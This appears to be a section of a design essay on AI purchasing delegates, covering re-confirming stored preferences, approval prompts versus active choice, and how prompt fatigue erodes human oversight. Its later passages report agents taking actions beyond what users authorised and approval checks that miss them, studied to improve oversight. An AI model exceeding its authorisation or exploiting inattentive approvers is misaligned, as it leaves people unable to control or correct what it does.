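Suppose a delegate tracks 1,000 preferences with two options each, and 10% of them change during the year. The delegate asks about each preference at the start and end of the year, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

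For the 900 preferences that stay the same, the answers differ only if exactly one is wrong. The first answer alone is wrong in 81 cases (900 × 0.1 × 0.9), and the second alone in another 81. For the 100 that change, the answers differ if both are right, which happens in 81 cases (100 × 0.9 × 0.9), or if both are wrong, which happens in one. The delegate therefore gets two different answers in 244 cases.

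| The two answers differ, and the preference | Newer answer right | Newer answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 81 | 81 | 162 |
| Changed | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Total | 162 | 82 | 244 |

The chance that the preference changed is 82/244, or about 34%. The chance that the newer answer is right is 162/244, or about 66%. A different answer therefore comes from noise more often than from a change of mind, but the newer answer is still about twice as likely to be right as the older one.

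When little is at stake, the delegate should act on the newer answer. If Hanna now says she wants cow's milk, being wrong a third of the time means she occasionally gets the wrong milk. But if she once said she always wants refundable hotel rooms and now says she doesn't care, a one-in-three chance of error is too high for an expensive booking, and the delegate should ask once more.

A third answer that agrees with the second raises the chance that they are right to 95%. If it agrees with the first instead, the chance that the first was right is 82%. These figures assume that a new mistake is independent of the earlier ones, which may not be true if Hanna misunderstands the same sentence in the same way each time. The delegate should therefore word the third question differently, for example by showing her two rooms with their prices and cancellation terms.

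Asking again is also useful when the answer stays the same. Before the delegate asks again, last year's answer has an 82% chance of matching what Hanna wants now. If she repeats it, the chance rises to about 98%.

The calculation changes if the old entry was a guess rather than something Hanna said. Suppose the guess had a 60% chance of being right when made, and the other numbers stay the same. If her answer contradicts the guess, the answer is right about 87% of the time, and the chance that her preference has changed is only 13%. The delegate can then usually accept the correction without a further question. It should also record that it guessed wrongly and recheck other entries with the same kind of support.

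The rates at which people make mistakes about their preferences and change them will vary by subject. People probably make fewer mistakes about a food they hate than about which of two similar hotels they like, and their tastes in music may change faster than their choice of seat. A delegate that asks many people could estimate both rates by asking some of them again after a few days, when few preferences will have really changed, and others after a year.

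### Subscriptions that people had stopped thinking about

No study yet shows what happens when a delegate asks people to re-confirm their preferences over several years. But researchers have measured what happens when something forces people to decide again about a settled arrangement that nobody normally asks them about.

When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen payment card, the customer usually has to give each subscription service the new details, or the subscription lapses. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used American card records from 2017 to 2021 to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. The services lost an average of 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but 8% a month around a card replacement. Losses rose at all ten services, whether the bank replaced the card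 6, 12 or 18 months after the person signed up.

Einav and colleagues estimated how often subscribers actively decide whether to stay. If inattention explains the pattern, subscribers do so in about 18% of months, or once every five or six months. Customers of the service with the least attentive subscribers did so about once every 22 months. On average, inattention raised the services' revenue from a given group of subscribers by 87%. Requiring subscribers to decide every six months would remove 45% of that extra revenue.

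The data can't show whether people forgot about their subscriptions or found them too much trouble to cancel. A second model, based on the trouble of cancelling instead of forgetting, fits about as well and gives an even larger average effect on revenue, about 120%. Some people may also have wanted to stay but not got round to entering their new card. Of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more, about 20% later came back.

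Even so, the rise in cancellations suggests that many people were still paying for something they wouldn't have chosen again. A delegate could make this worse. If Hanna's delegate renews a meal kit every month and updates the card details itself, a declined payment will no longer remind her that she's subscribed. If the company that provides the delegate earns a commission on the meal kit, it also has a reason not to remind her, so it shouldn't be free to decide which preferences the delegate re-confirms.

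### Organ donors and pension savers

Kessler and Roth's experiment also measured how often people change a long-standing choice when someone asks again. All 1,043 participants had a Massachusetts driving licence, learner's permit or identity card, so the state had already given them a chance to register as organ donors. When asked again, 102 of the 377 who weren't registered (27.1%) joined the registry, while only six of the 666 who were registered (0.9%) left it.

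People who had registered had at some point acted to show what they wanted, and almost none of them reversed it. If they had answered wrongly 10% of the time, more than 60 would have left the registry, so people can be much more accurate than that about a serious matter. Many of those who weren't registered may have only skipped the question earlier, which was then counted as a "no". Entries in Hanna's profile that rest on her own choices therefore probably need fewer checks than entries that rest on her not objecting.

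But many people also think they ought to support organ donation, and Kessler and Roth acknowledge that participants may have sensed that the researchers wanted them to register. The results were almost the same online as in the laboratory, which suggests that the researchers' physical presence made little difference, although people who disliked the subject could more easily avoid the online version. People don't feel a similar duty to prefer the window seat, so we shouldn't expect 27% of Hanna's unexamined entries to change.

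Britain also asks workers again about their pensions, but with the opposite default. Employers must enrol eligible workers in a workplace pension, and workers can opt out. According to The Pensions Regulator's *Re-enrolling staff in a pension scheme script*, employers must re-enrol certain staff every three years, including those who left the scheme more than 12 months earlier. The regulator's *Automatic enrolment declaration of compliance report* counts 1,078,000 workers re-enrolled by May 2026.

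The Department for Work and Pensions' *Employers' Pension Provision Survey 2019* (2022) drew on interviews with 2,968 private employers. Among workers enrolled for the first time, 9% opted out within a month, compared with 35% of those who were re-enrolled. The higher figure isn't surprising, since most re-enrolled workers had left a pension before, but 65% stayed for at least a month. A further 14% left later.

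The results were less favourable in a payroll survey by CIPP, a British professional body, where two-thirds of respondents said that most of the workers who had opted out before did so again. This may not conflict with the government survey, which gives more weight to large employers and covers everyone whom employers re-enrolled, including people who had left after the opt-out month. The payroll staff were describing only people who had opted out. Several of them also said that workers were unhappy about being re-enrolled and blamed the employer. Hanna might similarly blame a delegate that keeps restoring something she has turned down.

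The 65% may not all have changed their minds. Only 41% of employers who had passed their re-enrolment date had sent workers any communication about it, and those employers tended to have more people opting out.

| Number of employees | Employers that told workers about re-enrolment | Workers who opted out afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 30% | 20% |
| 5 to 49 | 62% | 26% |
| 50 to 249 | 71% | 36% |
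| 250 or more | 68% | 39% |

The 20% figure comes from few employers, and firms of different sizes differ in many other ways, such as pay. The pattern still fits the simple explanation that some workers stayed in because they didn't know they were enrolled. That may be acceptable to a government that wants people to save, but it's a failure for a delegate meant to learn what Hanna likes, because her silence would again count as a choice.

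### When nobody answers

Phones and computers already handle this problem for permissions, such as an app's access to the camera. Since Android 11, released in 2020, Google's phone system has automatically withdrawn sensitive permissions from apps that the owner hasn't used for a few months. If the owner opens the app again, it has to request them again. Owners don't have to answer questions about apps they have forgotten, and those apps stay without access unless the owner grants it again.

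This is a good model for entries that Hanna's delegate rarely uses, but it wouldn't catch the weekly oat milk. Apple's approach covers things in regular use. In the summer of 2024, a test version of macOS prompted users every week to confirm that certain apps could keep recording the screen. Users and developers complained, partly because many of these apps were tools they had chosen and used every day. Before the release, Apple made the prompt monthly, and a later update reduced the prompts for apps that people use regularly.

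The complaints are understandable. Someone who opens a screen recorder every morning has shown that they want it, so Apple learned almost nothing new by asking every week. But regular use is a reason to skip the question only if the use is the person's own, because the delegate's weekly orders of oat milk don't show that Hanna wants it. How often to ask in other cases depends on how much harm a wrong entry would do and how much attention each question takes.

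Permissions also have a safe default when the owner doesn't reply, which is to deny access. Many of Hanna's preferences don't, since she still needs a seat on the plane, for example. If she doesn't answer, the delegate should leave the entry unconfirmed and treat it like an expired preference.

The delegate can also learn a little about a question when Hanna doesn't answer it. She may have been busy, or she may not care where she sits. The delegate could offer "no preference" as an answer, so that she can settle the matter without inventing a preference. If she chooses it, the delegate could take the cheaper seat and stop asking until something changes, such as a much longer flight.

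## Requiring the person to choose when the stakes are high

If Hanna ignores a question about seats, the delegate can still pick one for her, and she loses little. For other decisions, it should wait for her to choose. Companies already build delegates that stop before risky actions, but there may be purchases Hanna would never want to hand over, even if they are cheap and safe.

### Approving a flight and choosing one

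Suppose Hanna needs to fly to Lisbon on a Friday, and one airline has flights at 06:30 for £120, 10:45 for £165 and 15:20 for £140. With an approval prompt, her delegate picks the cheapest and asks, "Approve this flight?" With an active choice, it shows her all three in random order with none preselected, and books nothing until she picks one.

As with seat 14C, a yes to the 06:30 means only that Hanna finds the booking acceptable. Suppose the delegate thinks there is a 50% chance that she likes early flights and a 50% chance that she would rather leave later. If 98% of people who like early flights would approve the booking, and 85% of those who would rather leave later would too, her yes raises the chance that she likes early flights from 50% to 54%. Now suppose the delegate shows her all three flights instead, and that 80% of people who like early flights would pick the 06:30, compared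 with 10% of the others. If Hanna picks it, the chance rises from 50% to 89%.

Hanna's choice can also put a price on the departure time she wants. If she takes the 10:45, she pays £45 to leave about four hours later than on the cheapest flight, and £25 to leave about four and a half hours earlier than on the afternoon one. The delegate can use both figures on her next trip, but only because the flights differ in nothing except time and price. If the airport and luggage allowance varied too, her choice wouldn't show which difference had decided it. Refusing an approval prompt is ambiguous in the same way, because she could be objecting to the hour or the fare.

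The delegate still draws up the shortlist, which limits what an active choice can do. If it offered Hanna three dawn flights, she would be making an active choice but would have no real alternative. The shortlist should include at least one option from outside her profile, and she needs a way to reject every option.

Leaving every option unselected doesn't remove the default either. If Hanna doesn't answer, she has no flight, and the fare may go up while the delegate waits. The question should therefore show a deadline and what will happen if she misses it. The delegate could, for example, hold a refundable fare until she decides.

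### What makes a decision consequential

A decision can be consequential because it involves a lot of money, can't be undone, affects other people, or matters to who the person is. Decisions often have some of these features but not others.

| Decision | Money | Can Hanna undo it? | Other people | Importance to who she is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pump for the boiler | £240 | Yes, until someone fits it | Anyone who shares her heating | Almost none |
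| Birthday present for her oldest friend | £25 | Not after the friend opens it | The friend | High |
| Non-refundable hotel room | £400 | No | None | Low |
| First meat in the groceries for a year | £6 | Yes, she can leave it uneaten | None | Possibly high |
| Reply to a cousin's wedding invitation | Nothing | With some embarrassment | The cousin's family | High |

A delegate that stops at every purchase over £100 would ask about the pump but choose the present without asking. If the limit were £20, it would ask about the present, but also about most of Hanna's grocery orders.

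Importance to the person is the hardest of the four to define. One workable test is whether Hanna would still want to make the decision if she knew the delegate would pick the same thing she would. She would gladly let it choose the pump, but she might still want to choose the present herself, because part of its value to her and her friend is that she thought about it. Better predictions therefore don't remove the reason to ask her about the present, although they would for an airline seat.

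The test also helps a designer decide which kind of question to ask. Hanna has no opinions about pumps and couldn't usefully compare three, so an approval prompt with the price and the heating engineer's recommendation suits her. Asking her only to approve the present would protect just £25 and leave the choice to the delegate, so she should pick it herself, or at least pick from several ideas. The delegate can buy bin bags without asking her anything, but an expensive holiday with her mother calls for both kinds of question, so Hanna should choose where to go and then confirm the total before the delegate pays.

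Effects on other people complicate this, because Hanna can accept a risk for herself but not on someone else's behalf. Telling the delegate to order anything for dinner doesn't settle what it may order for a guest with an allergy.

Hanna's behaviour is a poor guide to what matters to her. She may spend 40 minutes on a present because she cares about it or because the shop's website is slow. Asking her for a short list of things she always wants to choose when she starts using the delegate would be more reliable. She will miss some, and a list of categories can't capture a case like the meat, where the delegate adds something to a routine grocery order that conflicts with a principle. A designer could cover such cases by adding a rule that the delegate may not depart from a stated preference based on principle unless she chooses to.

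### When current products stop and ask

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission settings for apps that a person connects to ChatGPT, such as email.

| Setting | What ChatGPT may do without asking | When it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing | Before it reads or changes anything |
| Allow read actions | Read | Before it makes changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Read and make low-risk changes | Before some higher-risk actions; it may refuse others |
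| Allow all actions | Anything the app supports | No additional prompts |

The standard account-wide menu has no "Allow all" option, though a person may find one for a single app. Actions may need extra review if they affect another service, expose sensitive information or are hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending messages, deleting files, changing security settings, making purchases and sharing health information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier product that asked the user to confirm high-impact actions and had a "watch mode" in which the user had to supervise the agent on certain sites. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product.

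The rules for purchases are stricter. Muse checks before it buys, and in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase an agent makes through the wallet. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The scan is good evidence that Hanna is approving the purchase, but not that she has considered the alternatives. She chooses only the card from a set of options. Steele adds that the eventual goal is to give the agents more control.

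Payment protocols, the shared rules that agents, shops and banks follow to handle a purchase, can let an agent buy while the person is away. McKinsey's *Europe's agentic commerce moment* lists several, including the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). In the first version of AP2, which Google published in September 2025, the person signs a mandate that describes in ordinary language what the agent may buy. The mandate has an expiry date and can restrict the agent to certain shops or to refundable goods. The first version of ACP, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, gives the agent a payment token with a maximum amount, a named seller and an expiry date.

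Hanna could use such a mandate to let the delegate spend up to £60 at her supermarket before Friday. She could also sign one for "a birthday present for my oldest friend, up to £30, refundable". The limits would protect her money, but the delegate would still choose the present.

All these rules sort actions by the harm they could do. None has a category for decisions that matter to the person for other reasons. Under ChatGPT's rules, a message to a plumber and a letter of condolence are both outgoing messages, so Hanna might get the same approval card for each. If she approves a well-written letter that the delegate drafted, it does none of the harm the rules are meant to prevent, but her friend receives condolences she didn't write.

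A person can fill part of this gap. Hanna could select "always ask" for one email account, or tell a dot never to choose presents. Either would respect what matters to her, but only after she has thought of it and found the setting.

### Evidence from pensions and AI advice

An American company's pension plan provides some of the best evidence that requiring a choice changes what people end up with. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied new employees before and after the company changed how they enrolled. Until late 1997, each new employee had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k), a pension that takes contributions from pay. The company then replaced the form with a telephone line, and people who didn't call weren't enrolled.

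Three months after starting work, 69% of the employees who had to answer had joined the savings plan, compared with 41% of those hired under the telephone system. The telephone group took about 30 months to reach the savings pattern that the other group had reached after three. There was no penalty for failing to return the form, yet personnel staff reported that only about 5% of employees didn't return it. The form came in a packet with other papers they had to complete anyway, which probably helped.

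This wasn't a randomised experiment. The two groups started in different years, and calling a telephone line takes a different amount of effort from filling in a form. But the 28-percentage-point difference is large and suggests that many people who did nothing hadn't decided against the pension.

The organ-donor experiment by Kessler and Roth found no clear advantage for a yes-or-no question over a box to tick. This is compatible with the pension result, because everyone in the organ-donor experiment saw the question, whereas the telephone group at the company could avoid it for months. The pension result therefore supports asking Hanna instead of relying on her silence. It doesn't show that offering her three flights works better than offering one with an approve button, since an approval prompt also makes her answer.

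Carroll and colleagues also used a mathematical model to work out when a required choice beats a default. Requiring a choice works best when people want very different things and tend to put decisions off. A default works better when one option suits nearly everyone, or when people know too little to choose well. By this reasoning, Hanna should choose the present herself, since tastes and friendships vary widely, but the heating engineer's recommendation should be the default for the pump.

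Experiments on AI advice come closer to the contrast between approving and choosing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates while keeping the flavour similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. The researchers tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. In one, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise it. The other two made people either wait for the suggestion or click to see it.

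As a group, these designs led people to accept wrong suggestions less often than when they were shown a suggestion and an explanation, but people still accepted some. People rated the most effective designs worst, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more. A delegate that makes everyone commit to a choice first would therefore help some people much less than others, and a company that tunes it for satisfaction would probably remove the step.

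In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the same order of events with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, so committing first made them more independent but not necessarily more accurate. They also found the AI's advice less useful. The extra step didn't lengthen the task.

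That matters less for Hanna's present than for an X-ray, because she is the authority on what she wants to give. Before showing any ideas, the delegate could ask, "Do you have something in mind?" If it showed her a scarf first, she might keep thinking about scarves instead of coming up with her own ideas. But she gains nothing from working out facts without the delegate, such as whether an airline charges for cabin bags, so it should show her the charges before she picks a flight.

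### What people want to delegate and what they want to keep

In surveys, most people want help from AI more than they want it to buy things for them. Research by Signicat, which sells digital identity checks, found that 65% of consumers welcomed AI help with tasks such as finding information, but 69% were uncomfortable with letting it make purchases. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 19% would trust it with a small purchase and 8% with an expensive one.

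According to 商傳媒's *歐洲最新調查* (2026), the participants were 4,050 adults in nine countries who had applied for a financial product in the past year, so they weren't a cross-section of Europe. Signicat also benefits if companies conclude that they need better proof of who approved a purchase.

American shoppers gave a similar answer when the research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 of them in January. Even for everyday goods such as household supplies, at most 11% were willing to let AI make the purchase decision. The payment company Checkout.com found more willingness. *Consumer demand for AI shopping is forming fast* (2026) reports that 24% of consumers would never delegate purchases to AI. People in six markets also told the company they would let an agent spend an average of £177 per purchase without further approval, according to Retail Insider's *Checkout.com report finds consumer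 interest in AI shopping outpacing trust* (2026). A few very high answers can pull up an average, so a typical person's limit may be well below £177. With a £177 limit, Hanna's delegate would need her approval to buy the pump but not the present.

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, separated the steps of delegation more carefully. In April 2026, 5,026 people in its *AI Consumer Research* each considered three versions of one of five financial services. In the first version, the AI suggests what to do, and the person decides and does the work. In the second, the AI acts but asks permission each time. In the third, it acts alone within rules the person has set. The table gives the share who said they would definitely or probably use each version.

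| Group or service | AI suggests, person decides | AI acts after approval | AI acts within set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| People who have used AI | 48% | 40% | 28% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |

The version in which people keep the decision is the closest to an active choice, and it was the most popular even though it leaves them with the most work. Some may have preferred it only because they feared giving an AI the power to move money, not because they wanted to choose. They also saw the versions in order of increasing autonomy, which may have made the most autonomous one look worse by comparison.

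The survey also asked whether each version would make people more or less knowledgeable about their finances. For the AI that made suggestions, those who expected to become more knowledgeable outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 21 percentage points. The margin fell to 12 points for the version with approval prompts. For the autonomous version, those who expected to become less knowledgeable led by 8 points. On balance, people were less confident of learning from approving the AI's actions than from deciding for themselves.

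People have reasons besides money to make a decision themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen task per area. They imagined an AI that could do the whole task and rated how much of the task they would want it to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

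Travel scored highest at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37, household tasks at 2.09, personal finance at 2.07, creative work at 1.93 and emotional support at 1.51. Even for travel, only 21% wanted the AI to do everything, while 10% wanted it to do nothing. These figures are averages over five tasks per area, so they can't show whether a person wants to choose the flight but delegate the check-in. On average, fewer than 60 people judged each task.

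Two of the study's questions came close to measuring personal importance. People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, after the researchers accounted for trust, expected savings and other factors. Going from the lowest to the highest level of worry was associated with a modest drop of about 0.3 points in desired automation, while the same increase in trust in the AI was associated with a rise of about 1.9 points.

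How much a task's results affected the person's "long-term well-being or identity" made no significant difference. But this is weak evidence that identity doesn't matter, because the question combined identity with well-being. A blood-pressure reading, for example, matters greatly to someone's well-being and perhaps not at all to their identity. The fulfilment question fits the test of a perfectly predicted present better, because it is about what people would lose even if the AI could do the whole job.

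Wheeler and colleagues also asked those who wanted some automation how the AI should do the task. One respondent wanted it to find appointment times but ask before confirming, and another wanted to approve major changes. The researchers describe a general preference for bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the consequential decisions. Their count supports this less than the quotations suggest. Respondents explicitly asked to keep review, approval, override or a final decision in only 8.8% of usable answers, while in 48% they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself.

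Comparing Gibson's figures with that count suggests that wording matters. When asked what would make them more comfortable with an AI opening a financial product for them, 39% of Signicat's participants chose keeping final approval. The two shares aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the people were different, but people may value control when a researcher mentions it and seldom think to ask for it. Hanna might therefore go a long time without asking her delegate for a say over presents, even if she would value having one.

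None of these surveys followed people who had used a delegate for months. Participants imagined the benefits and didn't have to answer the questions they said they wanted to be asked. Familiarity may make people more willing to delegate. The higher figures for people who have used AI suggest this, but people who were keen to begin with are also more likely to have tried it.

### When someone would rather not choose

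Hanna may have bought a delegate because she is tired of choosing. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) that people often have good reasons to leave decisions to others. They may be busy, know too little, or want to avoid regret. Insisting that they choose anyway overrides their decision not to. Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism", and the term applies to a delegate that won't book Hanna's hotel until she has compared three.

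The objection is strongest when she really has handed over the decision. If she says, "Pick any hotel near the conference", she has stated a preference about who chooses, and the delegate should respect it like any other. The objection is much weaker if the delegate has only inferred from her silence that she doesn't care. It also applies only to what is hers to hand over, since a friend who receives the present, or a mother who shares the holiday, hasn't agreed to let the delegate decide.

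A standing opt-out for each category meets much of the objection. Hanna could require that she choose presents and travel herself, then drop the requirement for travel if she finds it tiresome. But a category like "presents" is broad enough to cover both a colleague's leaving gift and her father's 70th birthday, and she might opt out after the first without thinking of the second.

The timing of an opt-out also matters. ChatGPT's approval cards sometimes include "Always allow", which lets it carry out supported actions in a connected account without asking again. The person sees this option in the middle of a task, when they most want the prompt to go away, so they may choose it more because they are busy than because they have thought about it and want to delegate. If the permission stays in force for years, it becomes another old entry that Hanna has forgotten, like the one about her aisle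 seat.

The designer could make the opt-out lapse, as the payment mandates do. This works well for a project with an end date, such as three months of trips to Lisbon, but badly for rare events. Suppose Hanna opts out of choosing presents after her father's birthday in March, and the opt-out lasts six months. It will expire before his next birthday, so she will still have to choose the one present she had in mind when she opted out.

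The problem with common decisions is the number of renewals. If a person opts out of choosing in twenty categories and each opt-out lapses every six months, she would get 40 renewal questions a year, or about one every nine days, despite having asked for fewer questions. If she ignores one, the delegate must either keep choosing for her, which makes the opt-out permanent, or make her choose, which she objected to.

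Sunstein's own compromise is simplified active choice, which asks people whether they want to choose for themselves or use a default. The delegate could show Hanna a fourth button, "You choose", alongside her three flights. She could then delegate this booking and still choose the next one herself, and the delegate wouldn't have to guess whether she cares.

The weakness is that pressing "You choose" is nearly always the easiest response. Hanna might press it because she has no preference, or because she is busy getting off a train. If she presses it every time, the delegate will have interrupted her repeatedly and learned little about her flight preferences. Hiding the button would bring back the paternalism, and showing the delegate's pick beside it would turn the question into an approval prompt with extra options.

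A designer can still limit the damage. The delegate could offer "Ask me tonight" next to "You choose", so that being busy doesn't count as handing over the decision. If she does press "You choose", the delegate should record the flight as its own pick, as it would in a trial. She could also list a few things in advance, such as her oldest friend's present, for which the delegate leaves out the "You choose" button. She could still change the list later, but not while answering one of those questions.

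## What repeated questions cost and when people stop reading them

Pressing "You choose" takes Hanna a second, but first she has to get out her phone and work out what the delegate is asking, and afterwards she has to find her place again in what she was doing. Question cost is the time, interruption and annoyance that one question imposes on the person. Repeated questions also cause habituation, a decline in attention to a prompt as it recurs. Once Hanna stops reading the questions, her answers are much less useful to the delegate.

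### Seconds to answer and minutes to recover

The easiest effect of repeated questions to measure is the time spent answering them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to allow or deny every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. If Hanna's delegate asked ten questions a week, answering them at that rate would take her a little over an hour a year.

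Careful answers take longer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, often in ways the request alone didn't reveal. In one example, the user has said an auditor may see only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file into which it has copied the raw invoices. Each of four groups of 20 saw a different version of the prompt.

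| What the prompt showed | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16 seconds | 55% | 92% |
| The exact details of the action | 23 seconds | 43% | 90% |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 39 seconds | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 33 seconds | 24% | 86% |

Compared with people who saw a short description, those who saw the consequence took twice as long and approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. The difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even at 33 seconds each, ten questions a week would take Hanna only five and a half minutes.

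These figures leave out a question's effect on the work it interrupts. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, summarises earlier research in which people finished interrupted work faster but with more stress and effort, and often took many minutes to return to a task after an alert. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for programmers fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes for those working on a system's architecture or security.

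Interruptions probably do less harm than that during most of Hanna's day, but a few bad ones can take more time than all the answering. If one question in ten interrupts work that takes her ten minutes to resume, interruptions add an average of one minute per question, over seven times as long as a quick answer takes. The delegate can avoid much of this by asking about seats while she is booking a flight, and about oat milk when she opens her shopping list.

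### Why people switch questions off

Annoyance is harder to measure in minutes, but it shows in what people do to avoid being asked. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user complains that ChatGPT asks for confirmation every time it updates a field in Notion, a planning app. The user always says yes, and would like to allow such edits permanently or for 30 minutes at a time, with confirmation only for destructive actions. Apple's weekly screen-recording prompts drew similar complaints.

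In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how burdensome different questions are. Each question adds one point to a conversation's score, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have done without it. For example, an agent doesn't need to ask a customer to confirm their only order, but it does need to ask them to approve a replacement. Human judges compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference in effort, they picked the higher-scoring conversation as more effortful 75% of the time. Hanna may therefore mind three needless questions more than three useful ones, even if they take equally long to answer.

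People who get too many questions often turn them all off, including the useful ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some of these users had chosen a mode that allows everything because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session.

The largest figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for writing and running software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have either used a mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The 62% includes people who clicked once, perhaps for a harmless command, so it doesn't mean that most users have stopped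 using prompts altogether.

People can also have reasons other than annoyance for turning prompts off. An earlier Anthropic study, quoted by CFA UK, a professional body for the investment industry, found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, although The Decoder, a technology news site, describes that increase as small. Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Hanna doesn't watch her delegate work, so if she switches off its questions, she has no comparable way to catch a wrong guess.

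### What Claude Code users approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran most commands. Anthropic then replaced most of these prompts with an automatic checker and published approval data to explain why. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

If 97 commands in 100 are fine, a careful user will approve 97 of them, so the 97% doesn't show that people have stopped reading. An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

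Habituation would produce this decline, but repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have already had the habit of clicking "yes". Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the people who had already got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers.

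Hanna will probably do better than the testers. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the prompts mattered, so they may have focused on the code. Shell commands are also hard to read, while a hotel in the wrong city is easy to spot. In Yan's simulation, where prompts used plain language, people who judged every action refused about 60% of those that went beyond the assigned task. The two results aren't directly comparable, because only seven of the simulation's 18 actions went beyond the task, and some of those were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the simulation suggests 13.6% is too pessimistic for questions about everyday purchases.

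Anthropic was also justifying changing a product default, so it had a reason to choose figures that make manual approval look bad. The experiment would be more convincing if outside researchers repeated it with people working on their own code. Still, the catch rate was so low that it would have to be much higher before manual approval looked reliable.

The gap between plans and prompts suggests that format matters. Users see a plan before the work begins, when they are already thinking about what they want, and it describes a result instead of a single command. But users who reject a plan may only want an edit, and a plan also gives them more to object to. Suppose users objected to each step 3% of the time, as often as they reject single prompts, and rejected any plan with a step they objected to. They would then reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without reading any more carefully.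 The same arithmetic would apply if Hanna rejected a week's menu more often than a single dinner.

### What an automatic checker can't know

Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw and did no worse in long sessions. A checker can take over this job because danger depends mainly on what an action does. Wiping a company's database is harmful whoever runs the company, so developers can write rules that suit nearly everyone and test them on commands they know are destructive. Hanna's delegate could use a similar checker to stop a payment to an unknown account or a hotel booking for the wrong month.

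The checker would rightly approve seat 14C, because an aisle seat is safe. But whether Hanna wants it depends on a fact about her that isn't in the booking or any general rule. A second AI model that reads her profile can't supply this fact either, because it would find "prefers aisle seats" and approve the booking for the same wrong reason the delegate made it.

Even judgements about danger can depend on what the person wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

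A checker can still help Hanna by handling the approval prompts that protect her from harm, which would leave her more attention for questions about what she likes. But if a company replaces all its prompts with a checker, it removes those questions too, and her purchases would be safer without matching what she wants any better.

### How attention fades

The best evidence on habituation comes from security warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 students who used an experimental app store on their own Android phones for 15 weekdays. Each day the students installed and ranked three apps. A warning listed the permissions each app requested, and the researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. The students saw about five warnings a day.

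Students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. The other students saw warnings that varied among 16 designs, half of them animated, and their refusal rate fell only from 87% to 76%. Attention partly recovered after a day or more without warnings. In a companion experiment, brain scans and eye tracking showed the same decline and partial recovery over five days.

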